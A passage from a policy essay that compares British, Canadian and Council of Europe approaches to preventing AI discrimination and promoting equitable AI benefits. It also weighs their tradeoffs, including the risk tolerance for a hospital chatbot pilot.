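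A council can answer those questions badly without anyone noticing. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond* reports that the EHRC has admitted it lacks the resources to regulate AI as it would like. Computer Weekly reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none specialises in it.

As with New York's audit law, the duty falls on the buyer rather than the supplier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a parliamentary report from September, argues that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants an AI act and a new regulator. The government already plans something similar for facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of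 biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute and an independent body with power to enforce standards, so people in Ed Bridges's position might not have to go to court.

### Canada's standard for disabled people

In December 2025 the federal agency Accessibility Standards Canada published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the most detailed attempt to combine the two aims. Its first two principles are that disabled people should get equitable benefits from AI and should not suffer inequitable harms.

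On benefits, an organisation that follows the standard must make AI perform about as accurately and reliably for disabled people as for others. It must publish separate results for disabled people and monitor what happens to them in practice. If it funds AI research, it must direct some of that support to accessible and equitable AI. Before buying a system, it must pay disabled people or their organisations to test the system and have neutral experts confirm that the system meets the standard.

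The organisation must keep a public register of reported harms, barriers and contested decisions. It must count small harms that add up, such as when a chatbot, a job filter and an identity check each cause the same person a little trouble. If a system deteriorates until it no longer meets the criteria for disabled people, the organisation must stop using it and either fix or abandon it.

The standard also addresses a problem that an ordinary bias audit would miss. Disabled people differ so much from one another that many remain outliers even in data that represent them proportionally. Suppose exam software flags students whose eyes wander from the screen. Adding more blind students to the training data may not help a blind student whose eyes move unusually. The standard therefore gives her the right to ask for a human supervisor without penalty. A deaf patient can also refuse an AI sign-language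 system and ask for an interpreter.

This standard is more ambitious than the British duty because it requires equitable outcomes. But it is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. The agency can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for accessibility, who could seek to make them binding. Meanwhile, a public agency could write the requirements into its contracts, and a supplier that ignored them would risk losing the sale.

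Even if it became law, its requirements on benefits would be weaker than those on harm. The general requirement is only to "make efforts" to ensure equitable benefits. Most of the specific ones concern systems that an organisation already has or plans to have, and nobody would have to build a missing tool.

### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also combines both aims in its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*, which its ministers approved on 4 March 2026. It asks governments to prevent discrimination and to ensure that everyone has an equal opportunity to benefit from AI, if necessary through positive action.

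The two halves are unequal here too, with four paragraphs in the chapter on promoting equality and sixteen in the one on preventing discrimination. Governments should "encourage" helpful projects and "consider promoting adequate funding" for them. The examples are finding bias in data and decisions and combating hate speech and violence, so even promoting equality mostly means detecting harm.

The recommendations on harm are firmer. Governments should require companies to document their systems and explain decisions, and should set penalties large enough to deter. They should also consider shifting the burden of proof when a company is alleged to have done nothing to prevent bias, which would help a rejected applicant who has no figures to show bias. The recommendations are not binding, but governments have agreed to review their progress. The Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial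 Intelligence* lists practical tools for national use among the work planned.

### How the three designs compare

| | Duty to search for a fairer model | British equality duty | Canadian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that use models in hiring, housing or credit | Public bodies | Organisations that choose to adopt it |
| What counts as success | A smaller gap with about the same accuracy | Rigorous consideration of equality, before and during a policy | Comparable performance, equitable outcomes and a real alternative to AI |
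| What can be enforced | Little so far, because the duty is a proposal | Courts can declare a breach or overturn a decision, but can't choose the outcome | Nothing, unless a contract or a later regulation requires it |

The most demanding design is the hardest to enforce, probably because a government will more readily let people sue it for failing to consider equal outcomes than for failing to achieve them. The duty to search for a fairer model is a compromise. A court could check whether a bank had looked for one and whether it had used the one it found, and both steps would change who gets a loan.

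All three also deal more with systems that exist than with systems that are missing. A legislature that wants both aims could add a separate requirement to a British-style duty. For example, it could require each health authority to publish, every two years, a list of the groups its digital services don't reach and what it has budgeted for each. Patients could then challenge an authority that hadn't published a list.

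### Where the aims still compete

A rule can include both aims without providing enough staff to pursue both. Suppose a council's only equality officer has 200 hours a year for AI. Checking the council's existing systems would take 180, and planning a new service for deaf residents would take 100. If a court can punish the council for neglecting the checks but not for neglecting the service, she will probably do the checks.

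Protection can also reduce the money available for improvement. An agency might hope to save $200,000 a year by automating benefit claims and spend it on a sign-language service. The Canadian standard would require it to keep experts who can decide claims for disabled people who don't want AI to decide them. If it needs three experts at $50,000 a year each, only $50,000 is left for the sign-language service. The experts may well be worth the money, but funding them leaves less for another service for disabled people.

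The two goals conflict most over how much risk a useful pilot may carry. Suppose a hospital tries its new chatbot on 500 questions and a bilingual nurse finds no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3 divided by 500, or 6 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. If the nurse checks 20 answers an hour, the review takes 150 hours instead of 25, and patients go without the service for longer.

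The British duty would make the hospital look into the risk before and during the pilot, but would let it decide how much risk to accept. The Canadian standard is more cautious. It bars organisations from using uncertainty as a reason to delay protecting disabled people from a threat of serious or irreversible harm, but has no matching rule about delays in helping them.

The hospital can reduce the conflict by making the pilot safer. The nurse could read each answer before the patient sees it, and the hospital could leave out questions about doses until it had more evidence. It could also decide beforehand what would end the pilot, such as a second dangerous answer, to avoid arguments later. The chatbot would be slower and more limited, but patients would get it months earlier.
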